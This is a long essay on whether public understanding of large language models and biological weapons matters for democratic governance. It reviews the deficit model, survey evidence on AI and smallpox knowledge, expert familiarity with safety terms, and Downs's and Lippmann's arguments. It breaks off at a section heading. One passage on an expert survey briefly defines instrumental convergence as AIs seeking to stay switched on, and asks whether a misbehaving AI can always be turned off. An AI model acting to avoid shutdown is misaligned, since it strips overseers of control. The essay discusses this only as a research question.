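# Does public understanding of advanced technologies matter for governing them? Large language models, biological weapons and democratic control

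## What public understanding means, and what governing a technology asks of citizens

Public understanding of a technology is what the lay public, meaning everyone without professional training in that technology, knows about it. The lay public includes experts in other fields, such as a virologist when the subject is language models. In a democracy, these people elect the legislators who permit, fund or ban technologies, and a government's authority to do so rests on their consent, yet most of them could not explain how the technologies work. People have argued over whether this matters at least since the 1920s, when the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey gave different answers. The question is hard for both large language models and biological weapons because mistakes in governing either could kill many people.

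### The two technologies

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is built around a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows very large as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then tune the network on sample answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions, writes software and declines some requests. Nobody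 programs these abilities by hand, and researchers can trace only part of the calculation inside a finished model, so its makers find out what it can do largely by trying it.

A biological weapon uses a pathogen, such as the anthrax bacterium or the smallpox virus, or a toxin, such as ricin, to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It doesn't list forbidden organisms. A state may keep pathogens of kinds and in amounts that it can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as vaccine research. This makes offensive work hard to distinguish from permitted work, and the convention has no inspectorate to investigate. For example, a team that studies how a flu virus spreads between mammals, in order to spot dangerous strains early, may learn how to make one spread more easily.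 A defence laboratory may need a pathogen or toxin to test whether its detectors work.

More than a billion people use AI, but almost nobody ever encounters a biological weapon. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) draws a similar contrast between AI and nuclear weapons, which stayed under central control. Any internet user can try a chatbot, people with modest computers can adapt an openly available model, and AI affects health care and insurance even for those who never use it. AI users therefore have some evidence of their own. They may, for example, have caught a chatbot inventing a court case. On biological weapons, they have to rely on officials, scientists and journalists for nearly everything. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief because someone better placed holds it, without being able to check the reasons. Even with AI, asking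 a chatbot for recipes for months doesn't show whether the same model could help someone grow anthrax, so on that question heavy users are as dependent as anyone else.

### Kinds of understanding

Discussions of "public understanding" often confuse technical understanding with policy understanding, and mix in salience, attitude and trust, which are not knowledge. Technical understanding is knowing how a technology works, for example how developers train a language model or what lets a pathogen spread. Policy understanding is knowing what is at stake in a decision about the technology, what the options are, who decides, and who gains or loses. Salience is how much weight a person gives the issue compared with others. Attitude is whether she supports or opposes the technology. Trust is her willingness to rely on the people who run the technology or vouch for it.

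A person can have any of these without the others. An engineer who trains language models may not know which public body, if any, could stop a release. A parliamentary clerk who has followed an AI bill may know its penalties and every lobby's position, but not that a transformer is a type of neural network. A father whose son confides in a chatbot may care more about AI than about taxes without knowing how the chatbot works or what the bill says. Many people firmly oppose germ warfare but rarely think about it. A patient may trust the health ministry's virologists without being able to say what they do.

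Survey researchers have mostly measured something close to technical understanding. Their standard quiz, the Oxford scale, grew out of work by Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant in Britain in the late 1980s. It consists of true-or-false statements, such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria". Miller's idea of scientific literacy was broader and included scientific facts, scientific method, and the impact of science and technology on society. Knowledge of that impact is the part closest to policy understanding, but researchers have rarely measured it, as Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) point out in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. Much of the evidence on whether "knowledge" changes people's views of technology is therefore about knowledge of textbook facts.

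### What citizens do

How much a person needs to know depends on what she needs the knowledge for. *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, made this point and sorted the public into five overlapping groups, from private individuals to ministers and heads of industry. One group was citizens with civic responsibilities, but citizens govern a technology in several ways that require different knowledge.

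A voter in a general election chooses between parties on dozens of issues at once. If AI matters to her, she may only need to know which party is closer to her own aims. In a referendum, she needs to know what a yes vote would change. A protester needs a grievance and some idea of who could stop the thing she objects to. Her grievance can be justified even if she misunderstands the mechanism behind it.

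People who are consulted by a government, through written comments or a hearing, need to understand more. To comment usefully, they have to address the text of the proposal and the choices still open, and explain how the rule would work in their own trade. Jurors may need technical knowledge. If parents sue an AI company over a child's death, the jury may have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to it and whether the company took reasonable care. The court provides the technical knowledge through expert witnesses, whom the other side can cross-examine, and does not expect jurors to have it beforehand.

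A user can report harm from a technology while knowing almost nothing about how it works. She only has to notice that something went wrong and know where to send the report. The public does not use biological weapons, so the nearest equivalent is probably a doctor who reports an unusual cluster of illness.

Finally, citizens are the source of consent, even when they do nothing. The requirements of this role are the most disputed. On a thin view, people consent to a policy if they could vote out the government that made it. On a thicker view, they must know roughly what they are agreeing to, as a patient must before an operation. Even the thicker view does not obviously require technical understanding. A patient can give valid consent without knowing how to operate, as long as she knows the risks and the alternatives. For a technology, knowing these is part of policy understanding.

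### An example: testing AI models before release

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule requiring a government body to test every powerful AI model before a company may release it. A voter could understand this proposal at many levels.

| What the voter might know | What it helps her judge |
|---|---|
| How a transformer, the network design behind most language models, weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one | Very little in the rule itself |
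| That developers cannot simply read a model's abilities off its weights | Why anyone would need tests |
| That a test can reveal an ability but cannot prove that one is absent, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it | How much safety a pass buys, and why the testing would come before release |
| Which harms the testers would look for, such as help with making a pathogen or breaking into computers | Whether the rule deals with what worries her |
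| What else the legislature could do: leave testing to the companies, require outside auditors, make companies pay for harm afterwards, or do nothing | Whether this rule is the best on offer |
| Who would run the tests, who would pay, who could block a release and who would hear an appeal | Whether to believe the results |
| Who would bear the costs, including users who wait longer and small firms that can less easily afford the delay | Whose arguments to discount |

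Knowing how transformers work, which most people would call expertise on AI, seems to help this voter least. Some technical understanding does help her. If she thinks that passing the test certifies a model as safe, she will overrate the rule, and correcting her takes a technical fact, though one that can be stated in a sentence. Ter-Minassian holds that many decisions about AI concern social effects that anyone can relate to, but that governing it well also requires understanding training methods, robustness and explainability. It is less clear how much of that the voter needs, as opposed to the testing body's staff. Two voters who knew everything in the table could still disagree, because no test can settle how long a delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

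### The deficit model and its critics

Scientists and officials have often worked from a simpler view, which critics call the deficit model. It holds that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, and that information will end their opposition. On this view, citizens would worry much less about nuclear energy, microwave cooking or genetics if they understood the science.

Critics usually trace the deficit model to a 1985 Royal Society report, written by a committee under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The sociologist Brian Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, finds in the report the assumption that no rational and informed person could disagree with what science endorsed. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, could not find the model there. She traces its name to a draft paper that Wynne wrote in May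 1988 to criticise the idea. She seems to be right about the central passages. Bodmer's committee expected informed people to make better decisions, but it said explicitly that this was not because they would reach the "right" answer. Nor did it expect understanding to bring consensus. It also left society to decide whether new medicines justify experiments on animals. Elsewhere, though, the Royal Society did reason as Wynne describes. It gave mistaken beliefs about science and risk as a major cause of the public's demand for absolute safety in medicines and nuclear power.

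The best-known evidence against the model comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne's 1992 paper on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, saying the ban would last about three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid peat of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile and passed from the soil into the grass and back into the lambs. Farmers who followed the official advice to keep their lambs and wait lost their compensation as a result.

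The farmers had knowledge that the scientists lacked. When researchers fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the trial. The researchers carried on, but later quietly abandoned it for that reason. When an official proposed feeding the sheep on straw, a farmer remarked that he had never heard of a sheep "that would even look at straw".

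Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, where the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. The scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The farmers could not check this, but they could judge the scientists by whether their earlier predictions had come true, whether they admitted mistakes and whom they worked for, so a lesson on isotopes would not have repaired the farmers' distrust. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

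This is one case, and the farmers were specialists in what the scientists got wrong. Nurses or programmers who work with language models all day may be in a similar position. Probably few people outside laboratories and defence ministries have comparable experience with biological weapons.

Wynne agrees that the public lacks scientific knowledge, which he says is true of everyone, including scientists, but he denies that this explains the opposition. In the 1970s disputes over nuclear power, experts defined the risk as deaths from a plant's routine emissions and found it smaller than the risk of driving. Opponents were also concerned about nuclear waste, uranium mining, weapons and civil liberties, so understanding the experts' figure correctly would not have answered most of their objections.

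By 2000 British officials had accepted the criticism, at least in words. A House of Lords committee called for dialogue in place of one-way instruction, and the foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000) called the deficit model "less relevant today". In 2026 the Royal Society revisited its 1985 report and described a dramatic shift towards two-way engagement. Wynne thought that institutions kept renouncing the deficit model and then bringing it back in new forms, in which the public lacked trust, awareness that science cannot promise zero risk, or knowledge of the benefits.

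Survey evidence supports the deficit model slightly more than its reputation suggests. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and favouring science in general, after allowing for other differences between respondents. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Neither result shows that teaching people science would make them favour it more. The correlation also varies considerably between technologies, which matters because governments regulate particular technologies. Allum and colleagues review one earlier study which found that Britons with more textbook knowledge were less favourable to research on human embryos, and another which found that people who knew a lot about agricultural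 biotechnology tended to have strong views, some for it and some against.

Besley and Yeo argued in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026) that researchers had drawn too broad a lesson from such results, which concern the weak link between knowledge of textbook science and pro-science attitudes. They see substantial evidence that even one-way communication can change beliefs and feelings when it is about risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, or whether those in charge deserve trust. Information about who would test an AI model is closer to this kind of communication than information about how a transformer works.

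## How much the public, officials and specialists know

Most surveys of public knowledge about AI come from the United States. Those that measure knowledge mostly test technical understanding, and many only ask people to rate themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 12% of Americans thought they knew a great deal about AI, 35% a good amount, 34% just some and 17% hardly anything. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, most respondents said they had a basic or working knowledge. People outside the United States may rate their understanding lower. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported from a global study that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it was being used, although two thirds used it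 regularly.

These figures measure confidence. To learn whether the confidence is justified, researchers have to test the same people.

### Claims and scores on AI

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey, polled 5,154 US adults online in July 2026. According to its report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48% right. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

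Daily users make up 27% of the sample, so the figures for everyone else can be calculated. About half of the others claimed to understand the basics, and the others as a group scored just under 48%. Daily users therefore differed from them by more than 30 points in confidence but by between one and two points in score, which is less than a fifth of one statement. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more willing to use AI every day, so it is unclear whether use raises confidence or confidence leads to use. Still, daily use doesn't seem to teach people what the quiz tests.

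Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would average 50%. Whether the results suggest that Americans know nothing about AI depends on whether respondents could decline to answer. Rutgers University's summary of the 2026 survey mentions only the answers "accurate" and "inaccurate". In the first survey of the series, in late 2024, respondents could also choose "not sure", as Schumann reported for the university, and only correct answers earned a point.

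The meaning of a 48% score depends heavily on whether people guess when they don't know an answer. If they know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, they will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 on average. For a score of 48%, *k* is slightly below zero, so there is no sign of any knowledge. If everyone who doesn't know an answer instead chooses "not sure", 48% means that people know nearly six of the twelve answers.

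The 2024 results suggest that "not sure" answers affect scores. That quiz had eight statements, three of them true. The researchers put people with five or more correct answers in a "high knowledge" group, which contained 23% of the sample. Someone guessing true or false at random would reach this group 36% of the time. Some respondents may have believed plausible false statements, but many probably also chose "not sure", which lowered their scores. Education made less difference than one might expect, with 29% of people with graduate degrees reaching the high group, against 20% of those without a college degree.

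If the 2026 quiz also had a "not sure" option, daily users and everyone else could have similar scores but different numbers of false beliefs about AI. For example, if daily users answered "not sure" to 10% of the statements and the others to 30% (both figures are invented), daily users would have got 46% of their remaining answers wrong and the others only 32%. Daily users would then have more false beliefs despite their slightly higher score. This difference may matter more for governing AI than the average score, because a voter who knows that she doesn't know can look for advice.

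A survey from August 2025 is more informative on this point, because it shows which wrong answers people choose. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 adults and published the full dataset. The education researcher Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed it. He found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that they learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write. When the pollsters asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question, the replies were:

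| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a human who writes the answer | 6% |

With four options, guessing would give each one 25%. The margin of error was 3.2 points, so the 28% who chose word prediction is hard to distinguish from guessing. The 45% who chose the database is too high to be explained by guessing. These people have a definite picture of a chatbot as a kind of search engine, and regular users hold it almost as often (44%) as everyone else.

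Mishra worries that people with this picture will trust chatbots too much because they think somebody has checked the facts. This is plausible, but his own figures suggest that people can learn that chatbots are unreliable without learning how they work. Asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, 51% knew that it makes things up. At least 23% of the sample must therefore have answered correctly on hallucination and wrongly on word prediction, though some of them will have guessed right by luck. In June 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also found that a majority of Americans knew about hallucinations, and that only about a quarter thought generative AI could distinguish true from false. For someone deciding whether a court or a hospital should rely on a chatbot, knowing about these weaknesses seems more useful than knowing about word prediction.

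### Smallpox and biological weapons

The most detailed survey of public knowledge about a possible biological weapon is more than twenty years old. In late 2002 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, officials feared a smallpox attack, and the government was deciding whom to vaccinate. Between 8 October and 8 December, Robert Blendon's team at the Harvard School of Public Health telephoned a nationally representative sample of 1,006 adults. The team compared their answers with information from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and other government sources. It published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and *Public Attitudes, Beliefs and Knowledge About Smallpox* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2002) gives the answers in full.

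| Question | Correct answer in 2002 | Right | Wrong | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is smallpox contagious? | Yes | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Has the United States had any cases in the last five years? | No | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Has anywhere else in the world had any? | No | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Is there a treatment that prevents death or other serious consequences? | No | 16% | 78% | 6% |
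| Does vaccination within a few days of exposure prevent the disease? | Yes | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Does the country have enough vaccine for everyone? | Yes, according to the government | 16% | 83% | 2% |

The interviewers offered two answers to each question, so guessing would produce about as many right answers as wrong ones. The replies on vaccination after exposure roughly fit that pattern, but large majorities held false beliefs about treatment and cases abroad. Those beliefs may have come from the fact that most diseases Americans knew had some treatment, and from heavy news coverage of smallpox, although only 8% of households had actively looked for information about it in the past month.

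The wording of the question also matters. In another poll on which Blendon commented, 32% of Americans knew that there was no cure for smallpox once symptoms appeared, according to CIDRAP News' *Nearly 60% of public would want smallpox vaccination if available*. That is twice the share in the Harvard table who said there was no treatment. A treatment can keep a patient alive without curing the disease, so the two questions are not equivalent.

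The false beliefs pushed people in different directions. People who thought that doctors could treat smallpox or that the vaccine was dangerous had less reason to want it, while those who thought it was scarce had a reason to want it early. CIDRAP News' *Survey suggests most have misconceptions about smallpox* (2002) reported that a quarter of respondents thought vaccination was very or somewhat likely to kill them, when the actual risk was one or two in a million. Overall, 65% wanted the government to offer the vaccine to everyone immediately, on a voluntary basis, and 35% preferred to wait for an actual case.

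Many people would also have followed their doctors, whatever they believed about the virus. Of the whole sample, 61% said they would get vaccinated. The share rose to 73% if their own doctor and most other doctors were getting the vaccine, and fell to 21% if their doctor and many others were refusing it as too risky.

Blendon's questions are about a disease. They cover what people need to know to protect their families, and a little of what they need to judge a vaccination policy. They don't cover the Biological Weapons Convention, laboratory safety, or who approves research on dangerous pathogens.

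More recently, pollsters studying biological risk have tended to ask what people want, often after explaining the issue. In June 2026, for example, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) told respondents that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release, and that the tests would check whether the models could help with bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks. This is a reasonable way to find out what people think once they have heard a short description, but it can't show how many already knew about the tests or would have thought of them without help.

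### Central banks and nuclear weapons

Low scores are normal in technical policy, even in fields that have affected people's lives for much longer than AI. In monetary policy, central banks raise or lower interest rates to control inflation, which changes what almost everyone with a mortgage pays. In *How Much Does the Public Know about the ECB's Monetary Policy?*, Carin van der Cruijsen, David-Jan Jansen and Jakob de Haan (2015) gave Dutch households eleven statements about the aims of the European Central Bank, and on average people got fewer than half right. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to pick the head of the US central bank from four names, and only 24% chose Janet Yellen.

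Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *The Public Mood* (1984) that 81% of Americans thought US policy was to use nuclear weapons only if an enemy used them first. In fact the United States and its NATO allies had planned for decades to use them first if they could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. This is the most troubling result on public understanding of nuclear weapons, because the policy was perhaps the most important decision the government had ever made on the public's behalf.

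Answering that question correctly required no knowledge of physics. Following foreign news might have been enough, and even an engineer who could explain how a warhead works might have made the same mistake. On the thicker view of consent, it is also hard to say that Americans had agreed to the policy. They could vote out the government responsible for it, but most would not have known there was anything to object to.

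### What the quizzes miss

The quizzes on AI contain few questions like the one about using nuclear weapons first. True-or-false statements about how a chatbot works are easier to write than statements about who could stop a company from releasing it, and trivia is easier still. Knowing Yellen's name did not help anyone decide whether interest rates were too high. A borrower who knew that the central bank raises rates to slow inflation, and that this can put people out of work, understood the main trade-off even if she had never heard of Yellen. Similarly, an American could get all 12 of the Rutgers statements right and still not know whether any law requires companies to test their models.

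Questions about policy are hard to mark because the right answer differs between countries and changes when a legislature passes a law. Lawyers may also disagree about what an agency has the power to do. Some policy understanding, such as knowing who gains and who loses from a rule, depends partly on political judgment, so a survey researcher who marks one answer as correct may be grading people on their politics. These difficulties probably explain part of the neglect. But the subject can still be tested, since the nuclear question had a clear answer that officials had stated in public.

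Answer keys on technology also go out of date. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, gave American adults a quiz of 20 true-or-false statements, and 16% reached the pass mark of 12. One of the most common mistakes, made by 79%, was to think that AI could write basic software by itself, an answer that would now be marked correct. Even at the time, the AI researcher Andrew Ng was unsure of some answers, according to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from his company DeepLearning.AI. On whether AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays, he leaned towards "don't know", which would be marked wrong in most quizzes. He had helped to build a system that did about as well as radiologists, but such systems often did worse outside the laboratory.

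The smallpox questions are also out of date. The 78% of Americans who said in 2002 that there was a treatment were wrong, but someone who says so now is at least partly right. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, based on tests of its effects in animals because there were no human patients. The Harvard researchers dated the world's last case to 1977, but that was only the last natural infection. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England caught smallpox, almost certainly from a laboratory in her building, and died. Hers is probably the most relevant smallpox case for a voter thinking about research on dangerous pathogens.

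Chatbots have also changed since researchers began writing quizzes about them. Many now search the web before answering, so a user who has watched one do this and followed its link to a source has some reason to say that it looks things up. The option in the Searchlight survey was still wrong, because there is no database of exact answers, but it was less wrong than it would have been in 2022.

Experts disagree about some statements on AI, so researchers can't count the public's answers to them as misconceptions without taking a side. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Some AI experts hold similar views. In Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35% agreed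 that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. On the second statement, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 2.9.

### AI researchers, biologists and publishers

Field surveyed AI experts mainly to find out where they agree about the risks of AI and why they judge them so differently, but he also asked how familiar they were with AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied, about two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

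| Term | What it means | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make an AI system pursue what people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The prediction that AIs with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal to have AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly | 77% |
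| Logistic regression | A standard statistical method for predicting categories | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on their neighbours | 41% |

Everyone knew the eighth term, machine learning algorithms. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This contradicts his table, where 37% fell outside the unfamiliar group and so must have heard of it.

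The survey suggests that many people who are very good at machine learning have not read much about how it might go badly wrong, so their authority on the first subject doesn't automatically extend to the second. The safety researchers in the sample were less familiar with the harder terms from machine learning. But only one person in ten replied, and those who did may have been more interested in safety than those who didn't, in which case researchers as a whole know even less about it. Field also asked about jargon, and a researcher may have thought hard about whether an AI would resist being switched off without knowing that safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Expertise is also usually narrower than outsiders assume. Two in five experts were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, which belong to their own field.

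Biologists seem to be in a similar position. In the mid-2000s Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando ran seminars for life scientists at British universities to discuss whether research like theirs could help someone make a weapon. They found that few participants had thought much about the question or knew the policy debate on it. The participants understood pathogens far better than any parliament, but didn't understand the policy much better than other educated people.

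Even institutions that write rules for AI can describe it badly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that journalists, users, researchers and policymakers all rely on folk theories, by which he means informal explanations that contain some truth but leave out too much. His six are:

- Language models are just autocomplete.
- They can only produce the average of the internet.
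- They just memorise their training data.
- They remember everything about a user, or nothing.
- Their safety training is a filter that someone could remove from a neutral core.
- They think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

The first of these is compatible with the Searchlight survey, in which word prediction was the right answer. Lin accepts that language models predict tokens, but he objects to people who treat this as a complete description and conclude that the system can't do anything difficult. Developers also connect the finished model to search engines and other tools, which add to what it can do.

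Lin applied his list to academic publishers' AI policies as of April 2026. The large journal publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science told authors that AI systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has or lacks completely. He would ask which tasks an author wants the system to do and how reliably it does them. SAGE also warned that some models have learned only from data up to a certain year, so their knowledge may be incomplete. Lin replies that this depends on the product, since many look up current sources.

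Lin's first example is stronger than his second. SAGE wrote that *some* models *might* have this limit, which is true, and an author who checks her facts because of the warning won't be harmed by it. Lin also chose these passages to illustrate his list, rather than counting the errors in a sample of policies, and he found no publisher that made the mistake about safety training. He has shown that professional bodies sometimes publish imprecise descriptions of AI, but not how often they do, or whether authors or journals made worse decisions as a result.

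### Legislators and their advisers

Researchers rarely test politicians' knowledge directly, perhaps because politicians have little to gain from taking a test. They more often ask politicians for opinions, as in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. One exception is a British test of probability, a subject that bears on votes about risks such as pandemics and power stations. In 2012 the Royal Statistical Society reported that it had asked about a hundred members of Parliament for the probability of getting two heads when tossing a coin twice. Only 40% gave the right answer, one in four. When the society repeated the exercise ten years later, 52% did.

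Other evidence is anecdotal. At a Senate hearing in 2018, Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business whose users don't pay for the service, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads. The exchange is weak evidence that Congress doesn't understand technology, though commentators have quoted it as proof ever since. Senators often ask questions to which they know the answer, to get a witness to say it in public, and Hatch had worked on technology policy for years. Counterexamples include Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia who began studying for one in machine learning in his seventies.

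No legislator can be an expert on everything she votes on. Like voters, she depends on other people, but she can have a staff to inform her. For two decades the US Congress had an agency for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. The agency had roughly 140 permanent staff near the end, and it brought in outside specialists and interested groups for each study. It wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering. One, from 1993, examined the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and compared how many people each kind could kill.

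The office's reports explained the technology, then set out the options and what each would probably cost and achieve, usually without telling Congress which to choose. This gave legislators policy understanding, along with as much technical understanding as they needed for it. Critics complained that the studies took too long to be useful for legislation and that other agencies could do the work. In 1995 the new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own budget, stopped its funding, and the office closed that September.

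It is difficult to say how much this harmed American policy, because nobody knows what laws Congress would have passed after 1995 with the office's advice. Legislators had been free to ignore its reports, and they kept other sources of advice. The Congressional Research Service answers their questions, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a team to assess science and technology. But legislators who lack independent advice have to rely more on lobbyists, and many of the best-informed lobbyists on AI work for the companies that the legislators are trying to regulate.

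## The case for leaving technical judgment to experts

If most voters, many legislators and even some specialists know little about language models or pathogens, one response is to stop expecting them to learn. Elected politicians would set broad goals, and people with the right training would answer the technical questions, such as whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon or how likely a laboratory is to leak. At its strongest, the argument runs:

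1. Learning about a technology takes time, and one voter has so little influence that the effort hardly ever pays.
2. Nobody can check more than a fraction of what they believe, so in most fields everyone, including experts, has to rely on other people's knowledge.
3. Some mistakes with dangerous technologies are irreversible, and they harm people who had no part in making them.
4. People can have good reason to trust an institution without understanding what it does.

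Therefore experts should not expect the public to understand these technologies, or wait until it does before they act.

The premises come from different writers, most of whom did not draw this conclusion themselves.

### Rational ignorance

Economists call the first premise rational ignorance. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that a voter who studies politics puts in all the time and effort herself but benefits only if her vote decides the election. Her expected gain from studying is *p* × *q* × *B*, where *p* is the chance that her vote is decisive, *q* is the chance that studying switches her vote from the worse party to the better one, and *B* is the value to her of the better party winning.

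Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 from the better party's AI policy, and ten hours of reading would give her a one in ten chance of switching to that party. If she alone chose the government, the reading would be worth $1,000 and, at $20 an hour, cost her $200, so she should do it. But if she has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, the reading is worth a hundredth of a cent. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would make the reading worth her time in a national election.

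Downs allowed some exceptions. People may enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want information to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up a little without trying, from conversation or the radio.

Close elections don't seem to make voters much better informed. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* reports extensive ignorance among American voters in the 2000 presidential election and again in the next campaign, although both were very close. Downs's calculation roughly predicts this, since even in Florida, where 537 votes decided the 2000 election, no single voter could have changed the result.

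The calculation is very different for a voter who cares about other people. If the better policy is worth an average of $100 to each of 300 million others, and she counts their benefit like her own, the same ten hours are worth about $300, which is more than they cost. The figure could be much higher for a technology that could kill many people. Downs explained why a self-interested voter stays ignorant, but a conscientious voter may have good reason to read about AI or biological weapons if doing so would improve her vote.

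Downs did not think widespread ignorance was harmless, either. An informed electorate would benefit almost everyone, but each person gets that benefit whether or not she helps to produce it, so too few people help. In a passage from his 1957 book, which the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, he concluded that the election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed".

He added that when voters are ignorant, people with money to spend on persuasion gain more than their share of influence, because they can choose which facts voters hear. These include AI companies. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Rational ignorance therefore gives us reason to doubt that the public will learn about AI and to worry about who will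 advise the government instead.

### Lippmann's bystanders

Walter Lippmann had reached a similar view of voters more than thirty years before Downs, mainly by considering their limited time and attention. Lippmann, who had been an intelligence officer in the First World War, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, and that newspapers, propaganda and stereotypes supply most of these pictures. The Bulwark, an American magazine, notes that his second chapter opens with French generals spending hours on the wording of a press release while a battle went badly. Lippmann wanted bureaus of experts to collect facts for officials, and he didn't expect ordinary voters to read the results.

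In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann attacked the ideal of the "omnicompetent" citizen, who has an informed opinion on every public question. He couldn't keep up with public affairs himself, though they were his profession, and he had never met a president or a professor who could. One civics textbook he read described twelve city problems in eleven pages without explaining how a person with a job and children could follow them all. He thought better schools wouldn't help, because problems change faster than teachers can learn about them. The AI quiz from 2021 supports his point, since its answer key is already out of date.

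Lippmann distinguished agents, who do the work of governing, from bystanders, who can only approve or reject what the agents propose or have done. In his account, a person who votes is supporting a candidate, not expressing her thoughts about policy. But everyone is a bystander on most subjects. An engineer who trains language models, for example, is a bystander when a committee reviews research on bird flu.

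Some of Lippmann's evidence of public apathy is weaker now. He pointed out that turnout in American presidential elections fell from about 81% in 1896 to 52% in 1920, but 1920 was the first presidential election in which women could vote nationwide, and about two thirds of eligible voters took part in 2020. He is more convincing when he argues that nobody has time to follow everything, though a citizen may still be able to understand one decision that matters to her, such as whether the government should test AI models before release. Lippmann also expected the public to step in now and then and replace the people in charge, which experts can't do for it. To do that well, the public needs some way of telling when those people have failed.

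### Relying on people who know more

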